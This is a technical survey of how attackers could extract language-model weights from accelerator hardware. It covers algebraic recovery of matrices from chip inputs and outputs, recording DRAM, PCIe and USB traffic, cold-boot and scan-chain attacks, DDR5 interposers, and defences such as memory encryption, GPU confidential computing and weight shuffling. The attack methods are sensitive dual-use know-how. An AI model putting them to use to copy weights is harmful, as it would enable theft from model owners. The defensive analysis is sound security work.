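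Multiplying activations x by a matrix of weights W gives y = Wx. This is linear, so ordinary algebra can recover W from enough input-output pairs. Suppose the hidden matrix has two rows, (2, −1) and (3, 4), and the attacker tries two inputs.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Output (y₁, y₂) |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 7) |
| (1, 2) | (0, 11) |

The inputs differ by (0, 1), so the difference between the outputs, (−1, 4), is the second column of W. Subtracting that column from the first output leaves the first column, (2, 3), and the attacker now has the whole matrix. The inputs have to be linearly independent. An input of (2, 2) would have doubled the first output and revealed nothing new.

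Recovering a weight matrix W with n columns takes n linearly independent inputs. If the inputs are the columns of a matrix X and the outputs are the columns of Y, then W = YX⁻¹. The simplest choice is to set one activation to a known value and the rest to zero, so each output is one column of W multiplied by that value.

In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values used by attention each have 4,096 columns, so the attacker would need 4,096 inputs. At 20 tokens per second, the top of the range Li expects with an ordinary laptop processor, this would take less than four minutes and yield about 50 million weights, or 0.7% of the model. The attacker wouldn't need to extract the embedding table, which has another 131 million weights, because the host already has it.

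Llama models normally rescale the activations before this multiplication. If the device does the rescaling, the attacker can account for it because the formula is public. The attacker recovers any learned scaling factors already multiplied into the columns of W, and a copy would use them in that form.

Later layers are harder. After attention, the device passes the activations through a feed-forward block:

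FFN(x) = W₂(σ(W₁x) ⊙ W₃x)

Here, σ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Doubling the input no longer doubles the output, so subtracting one reply from another doesn't isolate a column. The result goes to the next layer's matrices inside the device. The host receives those matrices' output but not their input, and each reply mixes the weights of several matrices.

An attacker could collect enough data, since the block has about 135 million weights and each reply contains at least 8,192 numbers, so about 16,500 replies would supply as many numbers as there are unknown weights. Solving the equations would be harder. Li doesn't estimate how hard, and it would be unwise to rely on this difficulty as a defense. Li's version of Llama-2-7B also spreads 32 layers over eight dies. Someone who tapped the wires between the dies would see the input to the first layer on each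 die and could solve for the query, key and value matrices of eight layers instead of one.

Rounding makes recovery less precise, especially if the inputs are nearly the same. If the attacker in the example had used (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), they would have had to multiply the difference between the outputs by 100 to get the second column. Rounding the outputs to two decimal places could then make a weight wrong by as much as 1. An attacker who controls the host can choose inputs that are further apart.

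Rounding would help little with ITA's number formats. ITA uses 8-bit activations and 4-bit weights, and returns 16-bit results. The largest possible sum of 4,096 products is 128 × 8 × 4,096, or about 4.2 million, which is 128 times too large for a signed 16-bit number. Suppose the device therefore divides every sum by 128 and rounds to the nearest whole number. If an attacker sets one activation to 127 and the rest to zero, each output is 127w ÷ 128 before rounding, where w is the weight applied to that activation. Since w is between −8 and 7, this always rounds to exactly w. With coarser rounding, the attacker could combine more queries, and each weight would still have only 16 possible values.

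The chips of the Hardwired-Neurons LPU exchange similar information. In every layer, each chip multiplies its part of the activations by its part of the attention matrices and sends the result over a link to be summed. Someone who tapped all the links could apparently recover these matrices for all 36 layers unless the links were encrypted. The matrices hold less than 1% of the model's weights, and nearly all the rest are in feed-forward blocks.

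The HC1 keeps the key-value cache on the chip, so a buyer of a single card should see only the input and output text. To make ITA faster, Li considers adding 256 MB of memory to hold the same cache. Moving the whole attention step onto the device would also close this leak, because the host would no longer receive the direct output of a matrix.

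## Reading weights from memory and buses during inference

A programmable accelerator repeatedly fetches its weights from memory rather than holding them in a physical pattern that could be photographed. If this traffic is unencrypted, someone who can record it gets the weights without taking the compute die apart.

### One token's worth of traffic

A language model generates text one token at a time, and a dense model uses all its weights for every token. The weights don't fit on the compute die, so the accelerator has to fetch them from memory again for each token. According to *Tri-Stack-PIM* (2026), a proposal for computing close to the memory, memory bandwidth is the main limit on how fast a model can generate text.

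A dense model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits takes up 14 GB. Li assumes that reading one bit from DRAM takes 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), which gives:

14 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits per byte × 20 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit ≈ 2.24 joules per token

At 20 tokens per second, moving the weights would use about 45 watts.

An attacker who records all of this traffic for about one token, or 14 GB, gets nearly the whole model. The main exception is the embedding table, because the accelerator reads only the row for the current token. In Llama-2-7B, this table holds 131 million weights, about 2% of the model. An attacker who can also use the model can collect the other rows by sending it text that contains all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

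Servers usually generate text for many users at once and read each weight once for the whole group. This saves bandwidth but doesn't hide the weights from an observer, since every step still reads nearly all of them. The traffic also includes the key-value cache and other intermediate results. The observer can separate these from the weights by comparing recordings of different conversations, because the weights stay the same.

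### When the model uses only some of its weights

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of blocks called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. The accelerator doesn't need to fetch the others, so an observer has to wait until the router picks them to see their weights.

Suppose that each layer has 256 experts and that the router picks 8 at random for every token, with equal chances. A given expert then has a 1 in 32 chance of being used for any one token. The chance that it is still unseen after n tokens is:

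(1 − 8/256)ⁿ

| Tokens observed | Chance that a given expert is still unseen | Unseen experts to expect in a model with 60 such layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.9% | 14,880 of 15,360 |
| 10 | 72.8% | About 11,200 |
| 100 | 4.2% | About 640 |
| 300 | 0.007% | About 1 |
| 500 | 0.00001% | Almost certainly none |

Three hundred tokens are a couple of hundred words of English, so even a short recording would contain almost the whole model.

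Real routers pick some experts more often than others, and neighbouring tokens tend to use similar experts, so the wait is longer in practice. An expert picked a tenth as often as the average would have a 39% chance of remaining unseen after 300 tokens. Bringing this below 0.01% would take about 2,900 tokens, which is still only a few pages of text. An attacker who can send prompts can shorten the wait by varying their subject and language, and on a busy server other users' prompts already provide this variety. Even a copy missing a few rare experts would work normally on most text.

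### Seeing only part of the traffic

These figures assume that the observer sees everything, which is difficult on a large system. *DeepStack* (2026) points out that the largest models exceed the memory of a single chip, even one with stacked DRAM, so they must run on many accelerators. The 2-trillion-weight model mentioned earlier would need at least six B200s at 4 bits per weight. Depending on the system, each accelerator holds a few complete layers or a slice of every layer. In both cases, someone who taps one of eight accelerators gets about an eighth of the weights, which will not run as a model.

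The memory of a single processor is also divided into channels, each with its own wires. Processors usually spread neighbouring data over all the channels to read from them simultaneously. With 16 channels, a tap on one yields a sixteenth of the weights, scattered through the whole model. For the 14 GB model, this is 875 MB per token.

Because the weights don't change, an attacker with enough visits can move the tap from channel to channel and combine the recordings. Working out how the processor distributes the data takes some effort, but the attacker can do this beforehand on another machine of the same type.

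An incomplete set of weights can also be useful to an attacker. In *DeepSteal*, Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021) recovered some of the weight bits of image-recognition models and used them to guide the training of substitutes. They recovered the bits with Rowhammer, a software attack in which a program reads rows of DRAM so rapidly that bits flip in the row between them. Whether a bit flips depends on the bits directly above and below it, so a program can learn about someone else's data by watching which of its own bits flip.

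The substitutes reached more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, even though the attackers had at most a tenth of the labelled training data. These models are much smaller than language models, so the result does not show what share of a large model's weights a thief would need. Completing a partial copy could still cost much less than training from scratch.

### Weights in the host's memory

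The owner can encrypt the weights on the storage drive, but the host normally decrypts them when it loads the model. From then on, they are readable in its DRAM.

In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) took the weights from the host computer's memory with a cold-boot attack, which relies on memory keeping its contents for longer when it is cold. Their target was Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a small USB accelerator, plugged into a Raspberry Pi computer. They cooled the Pi's memory to −30 °C with an air duster and restarted the computer with their own software, which copied whatever was left. (They call this memory SRAM, but a Raspberry Pi's main memory is DRAM.) They estimate that the attack costs less than $10.

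Intel's software can encrypt the stored model, but this didn't help because the host had already decrypted it. The researchers recovered the complete architecture and got only 0.04% of the weights wrong. The copies lost at most 0.5% of their accuracy.

The researchers recovered 99.96% of the data at −30 °C, 99% at −20 °C and only 62% at −10 °C. At the higher error rates of some earlier cold-boot attacks, the stolen models lost up to 70% of their accuracy, partly because a single wrong bit in a floating-point exponent can make a small weight enormous. Such errors are easy to spot because most trained weights lie between −5 and 5. The researchers reduced the loss to less than 10% by correcting these errors and retraining the copy, without using the original training data.

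Repeating the attack five times and taking the majority value of each bit hardly helped, because the same memory cells tended to fail every time.

A bus interposer is a small board that fits between a memory module and its socket and lets an attacker copy the signals to a recorder while the machine keeps running. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built one for DDR5, the memory used in current servers. The setup cost less than $1,000 with secondhand parts and instruments, while earlier research had estimated around $170,000.

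Their interposer could monitor only one channel, while the Intel security features they attacked require at least 16. They worked out which addresses belonged to which channel, then changed the operating system to send the data they wanted through the monitored channel. They also had to force the processor to fetch the data from DRAM instead of its own cache.

The team used the interposer to extract keys from machines with encrypted memory, which is a harder target than unencrypted weights. But a key is only a few hundred bits long, so the experiment does not show that such cheap equipment could record gigabytes. Because the weights are read repeatedly, a recorder with little storage could capture a different part of the model during each token. This applies to devices that run the model from external DRAM. In a server with HBM accelerators, the weights normally pass through the host's memory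 only while the model is loading.

Intel (2025) responded that its protections do not cover this type of physical attack, so whoever controls the building is responsible for keeping interposers out.

### The link to the accelerator

The host then sends the weights to the accelerator, usually over PCIe. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020; presented at USENIX Security 2021) showed that a recording of this link can be enough to rebuild a complete model. The attacker places a protocol analyser, an instrument engineers use to debug PCIe equipment, between the host and the GPU.

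Interpreting the recording was harder than obtaining it. Running a model on one image produced millions of packets, many out of order, and only 1% to 2% were useful. NVIDIA does not publish the format of the commands inside the packets, and the packets don't include each layer's type. The researchers therefore ran models they already knew and noted which small GPU programs each type of layer used. By finding the same programs in the victim's traffic, they could identify the layers and match them with the weights.

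They tested three small image-recognition models on three consumer GPUs. Rebuilding a model took between 5 and 17 minutes, and each copy had exactly the same accuracy as the original on 10,000 test images.

The analyser could store 4 GB of traffic in each direction. The traffic from a 500 MB model exceeded this because PCIe and the GPU add a lot of control data. Zhu and colleagues suggested using an analyser with 64 GB of storage or capturing the model a few layers at a time. A current language model would need far more storage or many more attempts. PCIe normally carries the weights only when the model loads, so each attempt would require another restart. If the model doesn't fit in the accelerator's memory, however, the host may have to send part of it repeatedly.

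Encrypting the traffic is the obvious defense, but the GPUs of 2020 could not decrypt it. NVIDIA has since added this ability to its data-centre GPUs, starting with the Hopper generation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines it on an H100 and describes how the host and GPU agree on keys before they exchange data. The protection requires a special mode that the operator has to turn on.

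Other links have the same weakness. In a master's thesis at the University of Lübeck, Treff tapped the USB connection to the same Intel accelerator stick while a model was loading and recovered the model perfectly.

### Test access to the compute die

The weights travel from the accelerator's memory to the SRAM on the compute die. Lee and colleagues describe two ways of reading SRAM besides needles and lasers. An attacker may be able to keep the SRAM's separate power supply on while the rest of the processor restarts, so the data survives. Data that stays in the same cells for a long time can also leave a lasting imprint on them. Researchers have demonstrated both methods on general-purpose processors but not on accelerators. An imprint seems unlikely where weights only pass through the SRAM, but it could matter for a chip that keeps them there, such as the Groq 3 LPU.

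An attacker may find it easier to use the scan chain, the chip's built-in test circuit. *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain* (Potluri and Aysu, 2021) assumes that a company testing chips for their manufacturer knows the model's architecture and can pause a chip to read the outputs of individual neurons, but not the weights themselves.

The neurons in their networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. If all the inputs except one are zero, a neuron in the first layer outputs:

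max(0, w × c + b)

Here, c is the remaining input, w is its weight and b is a constant called the bias, which the attacker also wants. In one of the paper's examples, the output stays at zero until c reaches about 0.61 and then rises in a straight line. That example's weight and bias give an output of 0.03030 at c = 1.4 and 0.03415 at c = 1.5. Dividing the difference, 0.00385, by the 0.1 change in input gives a weight of 0.0385. Subtracting 1.4 × 0.0385 from the first output gives a bias of −0.0236.

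The second layer's weights are harder to recover because changing one input affects many neurons in the first layer, all of which feed into the second. Each measurement gives one equation with many unknown weights. The attack therefore recovers the layers in order, using the weights already found to calculate what reaches the next layer. A solver finds network inputs that switch on the required neurons.

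Potluri and Aysu report that their attack was at least 1.7 million times more accurate and needed at least 24 times fewer queries than three earlier attacks that used only a model's normal outputs.

Their networks were small, and many language models use smoother functions than ReLU, so the method would need changes. Also, a test company normally handles a programmable accelerator before anyone has loaded secret weights onto it. The attack is more relevant to chips with hardwired weights, or to devices that come back for repair with the model still on them. Manufacturers can prevent it by permanently disabling the scan chain after testing, though this makes faults harder to investigate later.

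### Memory inside the package

HBM moves the traffic from the circuit board, where an interposer can reach it, into the package. It also uses many more wires. Siemens (2026) lists 1,024 data connections for a stack of HBM3E, and the newer HBM4 has 2,048. Future accelerators may have DRAM bonded directly to the compute die, with far more connections than HBM4.

| Memory | Data connections | Distance between them | Where they run |
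|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 module | 64, in 2 channels | Just under 1 mm at the socket | Circuit board |
| HBM3E stack | 1,024, in 16 channels | Tens of micrometres | Interposer |
| HBM4 stack | 2,048, in 32 channels | Tens of micrometres | Interposer |
| DRAM bonded to the compute die | Up to 110,000 connections of all kinds per mm² | 3 micrometres | Between the two dies |

A package with eight HBM4 stacks would have 16,384 data wires, each carrying a tiny share of every matrix. The eight-needle probing station mentioned earlier would need 2,048 placements to cover them all, while the package kept working. Each wire can carry 8 billion bits per second, according to Flaherty's *HBM4 standard doubles channel count for AI boost*. At that speed, touching a wire with a needle could distort the signal.

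Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA does not claim its confidential computing can stop someone who opens the package to probe the HBM. They consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. This judgement seems reasonable, but it isn't based on an experiment. No one appears to have published a demonstration of reading live data from HBM, but that does not prove that HBM is safe. Few academic groups can afford to ruin a series of expensive accelerators, and a government laboratory that succeeded would probably keep quiet. They may also be overestimating the difficulty, since the DDR5 interposer cost less than a hundredth of the earlier estimate.

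Putting memory in the package does not rule out cold-boot attacks either. Won and colleagues note that an attacker who can't remove stacked memory may still be able to read it by exploiting a weakness in how the device starts up. The accelerator should therefore erase its memory before it runs any software the owner doesn't trust.

Designers are trying to bring memory and computation even closer together, mainly to save time and energy. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) describes two approaches. The first puts computing circuits into the base die, the bottom layer of an HBM stack, so the weights these circuits use never have to cross the interposer.

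Stacked designs could leak weights in a different way if the main processor still does part of the work. *Tri-Stack-PIM* reports that some earlier stacked designs typically do only the matrix multiplications near the memory and leave the rest to the host processor. The wires between the memory and the processor then carry the inputs and outputs of each matrix, so an observer could solve for the weights, as with the hardwired chip ITA. Ordinary text would supply the inputs, and the observer would need at least one token for each column of the matrix. Nobody seems to have tried this on such hardware, and rounding would make it harder, but designers should encrypt the outputs as carefully as the weights.

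The second approach places DRAM directly on the compute die. *Tasa* (2025) describes designs in which each small block of memory has its own channel to the processor core beneath it. These designs have no shared bus to tap, and an attacker would have to grind through one of the dies to reach the connections.

Bonding also saves a lot of energy. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) gives 0.66 to 0.88 picojoules per bit, so reading the 14 GB model once would take less than 0.1 joules, compared with Li's 2.24 joules. Chip companies therefore have a commercial reason to adopt a design that also makes probing harder.

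The need for cooling could reduce the security benefit of 3D stacking. A stack has less surface through which to lose heat, and designers have not settled whether the compute die should be at the top or the bottom. The die is easier to cool at the top, but its back may be open to a laser there, whereas at the bottom the memory covers it.

However designers stack the dies, the weights must enter the package from outside every time the machine starts, and an attacker who can force a restart can make the host send them again. Hiding the memory traffic inside the package therefore protects the weights only if they are still encrypted when they arrive.

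## Encrypting weights outside the compute die

If the owner encrypts the weights, someone who copies the memory or records the bus gets only ciphertext. The accelerator decrypts the weights on the compute die just before it uses them.

Encryption shrinks the secret that the hardware has to hide. An AES key is at most 32 bytes (256 bits), while the 8-billion-weight model takes up 4 GB at 4 bits per weight, 125 million times as much. Lee and colleagues note that the security of encrypted memory depends on keeping this key secret, for example in a special register on the chip. A register is small enough to bury under another die, surround with sensors and erase instantly, which would be impractical for gigabytes of weights. But an attacker who reads the key with a laser, as researchers have done with keys in FPGAs, can decrypt the whole model.

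Computing directly on encrypted data is possible but slow. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) lists slowdowns of roughly 100 and 1,000 times for two such systems running a small image-recognition network. Practical designs therefore decrypt the weights on the die before the multipliers use them, and assume that nobody can look inside the die.

### How memory encryption works

AES turns 16 bytes of data into 16 bytes of ciphertext. The simplest scheme encrypts every 16-byte block of memory this way, but identical blocks then produce identical ciphertext, so an observer can see where the data repeats. The scheme also slows down every read, because decryption can't start until the data arrives from memory.

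Counter mode solves both problems. The chip encrypts a number, called the counter, and uses the result as a pad. It then combines the pad with the data by an operation called XOR (⊕), which flips each bit of the data where the pad has a one. Applying the same pad again restores the data. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *MgX*, describe the version that secure processors use:

ciphertext = data ⊕ AES(key, address ∥ version)

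The sign ∥ means the chip joins the two numbers into one. The address gives each memory location its own pad. The version number increases whenever the chip writes to a location, so new data gets a new pad.

In counter mode, the chip can prepare the pad while it waits for the data, because it already knows the address. Naskar (2026), in *TESSERA*, measured 16.8 nanoseconds to produce a pad for 64 bytes and 43.2 nanoseconds to fetch data from memory on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and other devices. The pad is therefore ready before the data arrives. If AES had to wait for the data, each read would take 60 nanoseconds, and by Naskar's estimate the throughput would drop to 72%.

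Using the same pad twice is dangerous. Suppose the pad is 10110110 and the chip uses it for two weights.

| Weight | Ciphertext |
|---|---|
| 00101101 | 10011011 |
| 00000000 | 10110110 |

If two weights are encrypted with the same pad and the second weight is zero, the second ciphertext is the pad itself, because XOR with zero changes nothing. An attacker who guesses that the second weight is zero can then decrypt the first. Neural networks often contain many zeros, since developers set unimportant weights to zero to reduce computation, so a pad that repeats from block to block would leak much of the model.

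XTS, the other common method, encrypts the data itself but mixes in a number T, which the chip calculates from the address with a second key:

ciphertext = AES(key, data ⊕ T) ⊕ T

It needs no version numbers, which makes it attractive for servers with a lot of memory. However, the encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

| Method | Same data at two addresses | Same data written twice to one address | Extra data to keep |
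|---|---|---|---|
| AES on each block alone | Same ciphertext | Same ciphertext | None |
| XTS | Different ciphertext | Same ciphertext | None |
| Counter mode with versions | Different ciphertext | Different ciphertext | Version numbers |

### Tampering and replay

Encryption does not stop an attacker from changing the data. In counter mode, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted weight. To detect such changes, the chip calculates a short tag, called a message authentication code, from the ciphertext, the address and the version number, and checks it whenever it reads the block. The calculation uses a secret key, so an attacker can't produce a valid tag for altered data.

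Tags alone do not prevent replay. An attacker can record a block with its version number and tag, wait until the chip has overwritten them, and then put all three back, which works because they still match each other. The chip could detect this by storing the latest version number of every block, but there are far too many to keep on the die.

The usual solution is a Merkle tree. The chip calculates a fingerprint of each group of version numbers, then a fingerprint of each group of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left, which it keeps on the die. If an attacker restored an old version number, the recalculated fingerprint would no longer match the stored one. But checking a block can require several extra memory reads, one for each level of the tree.

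These extras add substantially to memory traffic and slow inference. According to *MgX*, Intel's SGX, a system for protecting software from the rest of the computer, used a 56-bit version number for every 64 bytes of data, which adds 11% to both storage and traffic. In *GuardNN*'s simulation of Intel's scheme on an accelerator modelled on Google's first TPU, memory traffic during inference rose by 35.3% on average, and inference took 1.25 times as long.

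Tampering can indirectly help a thief read the weights. Protected software on an ordinary processor is allowed to output secrets, so an attacker who alters it may get it to output ones it should have kept private. Hua and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their accelerator no instruction that outputs secret data unencrypted. They argue that an owner who cares only about secrecy can then leave out the integrity checks, even if the attacker controls the host.

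### Why weights need less protection than changing data

The weights don't change during inference, so they can all share one constant version number, and the chip doesn't have to fetch version numbers from memory or build a tree over them. Replay is also pointless because there is no older version to put back. When the owner loads new weights, a GuardNN accelerator increments a single counter on the die.

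Intermediate results change, but an accelerator writes them in a regular order, so it can compute their version numbers from a few counters on the die, such as how many inputs it has processed and how often it has written results for the current one. Hua and colleagues set two conditions for such a scheme. Each write to an address must have a different version number. Reads can come in any order, but each must use the number from the latest write to that address.

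The chip still needs the tags, but it can use fewer of them. An 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes of data adds 12.5% to the traffic, while one for every 512 bytes adds 1.6%. GuardNN's prototype uses an accelerator that writes 512 bytes at a time, which suits the larger block.

Large blocks can add memory traffic when the accelerator needs only part of one, because it has to fetch the whole block to check the tag. Lee and colleagues explain that this often happens with intermediate results, which one layer writes in pieces of one shape and the next reads in pieces of another. They cite a study in which choosing the blocks carefully improved performance by up to 33%. Weights should be easier to handle, since no layer rewrites them and the owner can arrange them to match how the accelerator reads them.

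With these savings, GuardNN's full protection added 2.4% to memory traffic in the simulation and made VGG, an image-recognition network, about 5% slower. The paper gives the average slowdown as 1.05%, but this is probably a misprint for 1.05 times. MgX reportedly adds less than 1% overhead on neural networks, compared with 20% to 30% for general-purpose protection.

### Accelerator designs and their costs

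The GuardNN group also built a prototype on an FPGA, with encryption but no integrity checks. It was at most 3.1% slower than the unprotected accelerator. The main limit was the speed of its three AES circuits, and adding a fourth would have cut the maximum slowdown to 1.9%.

To load a model, the owner checks a certificate for the accelerator's private key, agrees on a temporary key with the accelerator, and sends the weights encrypted under that temporary key. The accelerator decrypts the weights and encrypts them again under a memory key that never leaves the die. This protects the weights even from the host's administrator, but it relies on an honest manufacturer to put the private key into the chip. The design treats the model's architecture as public and does not defend against attackers who measure power or radio emissions.

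In 2022, Che and Wang proposed *DNNCloak*, which shuffles the weights within each small matrix and, to save work, encrypts only the data needed to restore their order. That data is about 10% of what full encryption would cover. The weights themselves stay readable but out of order.

The evidence for its security comes from retraining tests. Che and Wang gave a simulated attacker a tenth of the training data for an image-recognition network, and the attacker did no better with the shuffled weights than with fully encrypted ones. Encrypting only some of the weights was less reliable. With 20% of them encrypted, an attacker could retrain the network to more than 85% accuracy. These tests cover only one kind of attack. A 3 by 3 matrix has only 362,880 possible orders, so the protection depends on the attacker being unable to check the matrices one at a time.

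In simulation, DNNCloak needed 14% fewer memory cycles than an unprotected model, while full encryption needed 59% more. The saving came from removing 40% of the weights. Without this step, DNNCloak needed 26% more cycles than the unprotected model, mostly because it also disguises the layers.

The scheme is poorly suited to current language models. The order and position data for nine weights take up to 45 bits, which is 7.8% of the size of the weights if each takes 64 bits, as Che and Wang assume. But nine 4-bit weights take only 36 bits, so encrypting the weights themselves would take less work.

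Tessera is a 2026 design for phones, robots and similar devices whose main processor and neural processing unit (NPU), a small accelerator, share the same DRAM. To show the danger of sharing, Naskar loaded three small models on the Jetson AGX Xavier and read all their weights out of the shared memory with no wrong bytes. The attack needed administrator rights, which the owner of a device often has or can get, but no software flaw or instruments.

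In Tessera, a decryption circuit sits between the memory and the NPU. It decrypts 64 bytes at a time and passes the result directly to the NPU's SRAM, which the main processor can't read. Only the part of the model in use is decrypted at any time. If the operating system interrupts the NPU to run another task, the hardware erases that SRAM and the key register before the new task starts.

Naskar projects a 1.6% loss of memory bandwidth, calculated from measured delays because no Tessera chip exists. AES ran in software in place of the planned circuit. Naskar also claims that Intel's and AMD's memory encryption must fetch 4,096 bytes at a time, up to 32 times more than the NPU needs. This comparison is doubtful, because *MgX* describes processors as encrypting individual cache blocks, which are typically 64 bytes.

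The published counter formula also needs revision. It gives each 64-byte piece one counter value, but AES produces only 16 bytes of pad from each value, so each piece needs four different values that do not overlap with those of the next piece. Numbering the 16-byte blocks would fix this, but it would reduce the maximum model size from 256 GB to 64 GB. The pads also depend on physical addresses in the customer's device. Because the developer encrypts the weights before shipping them, the device would have to load each model at an address fixed in advance.

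Naskar names the lack of integrity checks as the most important gap. An attacker who can write to the memory could change weights unnoticed.

| Design | What an attacker sees in memory | Detects tampering | Reported cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardNN, encryption only | Ciphertext | No | Up to 3.1% slower | FPGA |
| GuardNN, full protection | Ciphertext | Yes | About 5% slower on VGG | Simulation |
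| MgX | Ciphertext | Yes | Less than 1% | Tests based on an open-source accelerator |
| DNNCloak | Shuffled weights, encrypted order | No | 26% more memory cycles, or 14% fewer with pruning | Simulation |
| Tessera | Ciphertext | No | 1.6% less bandwidth | Calculation from measured delays |

### Confidential computing on GPUs

Confidential computing runs a workload in an environment that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator. Before it receives any secrets, the environment must provide an attestation, a signed statement identifying its hardware and software. On a server with GPUs, the processor isolates a virtual machine, and the GPU joins it after both have authenticated and agreed on keys.

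*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes what NVIDIA's version protects. NVIDIA's version and the processor's own memory encryption together protect the weights on their way to the multipliers as follows.

| Place | State of the weights |
|---|---|
| Storage drive | Encrypted by the owner |
| Host processor | Readable, inside the isolated virtual machine |
| Host DRAM | Encrypted by the processor |
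| PCIe link | Encrypted |
| Links between GPUs in one protected group | Encrypted |
| Network between racks | Readable unless the owner adds encryption |
| HBM | Readable, with access controls |
| Compute die | Readable |

NVIDIA advertises protected links between GPUs as a feature of its Blackwell generation. Older Hopper systems may differ, so the links in a given system are worth checking before anyone relies on them.

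The entry for HBM matters most for physical extraction. Jain and colleagues report that Hopper and Blackwell hardware blocks unauthorized software from reading HBM but stores the weights there unencrypted. The evidence for Blackwell is weaker, because the study they cite, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, examined an H100, which is a Hopper chip. For the newer Vera Rubin systems, Jain and colleagues say only that the protected group can span a whole rack. An owner should assume that HBM is readable on all three generations unless NVIDIA's documentation for the exact product says otherwise.

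Jain and colleagues argue that encrypting HBM would slow down every access too much. The main problem may be power. Naskar estimates that AES takes about 0.5 picojoules per bit in a 28 nm process. At the Rubin accelerator's 22,000 GB per second, that would be:

22 × 10¹² bytes per second × 8 bits per byte × 0.5 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit = 88 watts

The AES circuit that Hua and colleagues used for their estimate takes almost eight times as much energy per bit, which would bring the total to about 680 watts. A modern process would reduce both figures considerably. Encrypting HBM would therefore use a lot of power, but it doesn't look impossible. Weights would be the best data to encrypt first, because they need neither stored version numbers nor a tree.

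Confidential computing also reduces speed, by about 10% to 20% according to figures cited by Jain and colleagues, who say that most inference today runs without it.

### Shuffling the weights in HBM

CloakLM is a software defense for GPUs whose memory or links an attacker can read. It changes where the weights are without encrypting them.

Software for running language models normally puts the weights in large continuous stretches of memory, in layer order. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their contents over HBM in 2 MB pages. The GPU's page tables, which translate program addresses into physical locations, record where each page is, so the model still runs normally. CloakLM also fills the PCIe link with useless traffic to slow down anyone copying data through it.

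To test the scattering, Jain and colleagues copied the contents of HBM and tried to put the pages back in order. They reconstructed up to 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours without the defense, but could not reconstruct even 64 MB in the same time with it. Scattering the pages took one to three seconds and did not measurably slow inference when done only at the start. The useless traffic raised the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, which is still short.

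The attackers in this test looked for continuous stretches of memory and tried them in different orders until the model gave a known correct answer. With 64 MB in 32 separate pages, there are about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, so their failure is unsurprising. A better attacker would use the contents of the pages, each of which holds about a million intact 16-bit weights. If the secret model is a modified version of a public one, most pages should closely resemble a page of the public model, and the attacker could use those matches to put them in order.

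The page tables are another weakness. Jain and colleagues' threat model excludes attackers who can read them, but GPUs usually keep page tables in their own memory. A complete copy of HBM might therefore include the address mappings needed to reassemble the model.

The evidence for protection against bus recorders is weaker still. The researchers simulated the PCIe traffic instead of tapping a real link, and their target was a small image classifier. The stolen copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing between two classes. Every weight still crosses the link unencrypted, so a recorder would capture the complete set. Jain and colleagues acknowledge these limits in general terms and describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy".

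### Interposers against encrypted memory

Three attacks published in 2025 showed that someone with a cheap bus interposer can defeat the encryption of a server's ordinary DRAM. The attacks worked without breaking AES because Intel and AMD had left out protections to make encryption practical for large memories.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Battering RAM* | DDR4 | About $50 | Read and changed data protected by Intel SGX; undermined AMD's protected virtual machines |
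| *WireTap* | DDR4 | Less than $1,000 | Recovered an Intel SGX attestation key |
| *TEE.fail* | DDR5 | Less than $1,000 | Recovered Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from AMD's protected virtual machines |

Early versions of SGX used version numbers and an integrity tree, but protected only 128 MB of memory. Intel's later server processors protect far more memory and dropped both mechanisms because the overhead would have been too high. Like AMD's, they use deterministic encryption.

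In *Battering RAM*, De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues built an interposer that behaves normally while the server starts and checks its memory, then redirects some addresses to other locations. The attacker can then capture encrypted data and write it back to a different address or at a later time. An integrity tree would have detected the old data, but the targeted processors don't have one.

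*WireTap* and *TEE.fail*, from overlapping teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, describe attacks that read traffic on the memory bus without changing it. An attacker who can get the processor to write known values to an address can record the ciphertext of each one. If the same ciphertext later appears at that address, the attacker knows which value was written. The researchers used this to recognize secret numbers that the processor handles while signing. Anyone who learns one of these numbers can calculate the signing key from the finished signature.

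This kind of listening is much less useful against weights. A 16-byte block holds 32 weights of 4 bits, which have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, too many for the attacker to list. Signing is vulnerable to it because it handles a series of small values that the attacker can predict. *Battering RAM* is a more direct threat because it lets an attacker read protected memory, including any weights the host keeps there.

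AMD and Intel both replied that they do not promise their products will stop physical attacks of this kind. New firmware can't restore the missing protections without substantial overhead.

Chuang and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that forged attestation evidence from the processor also undermines NVIDIA's confidential computing, even though the attacks did not extract a key from a GPU. The GPU relies on a virtual machine on the processor to check its attestation and send it the weights. A remote owner may therefore see valid attestations from a genuine processor and a genuine GPU while the workload runs without protection.

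### Key release and stolen attestation keys

Owners increasingly want to use attestation to control their weights on other people's machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026. The owner gives the customer encrypted weights and keeps the decryption key with a key broker, a program that releases the key only to approved systems.

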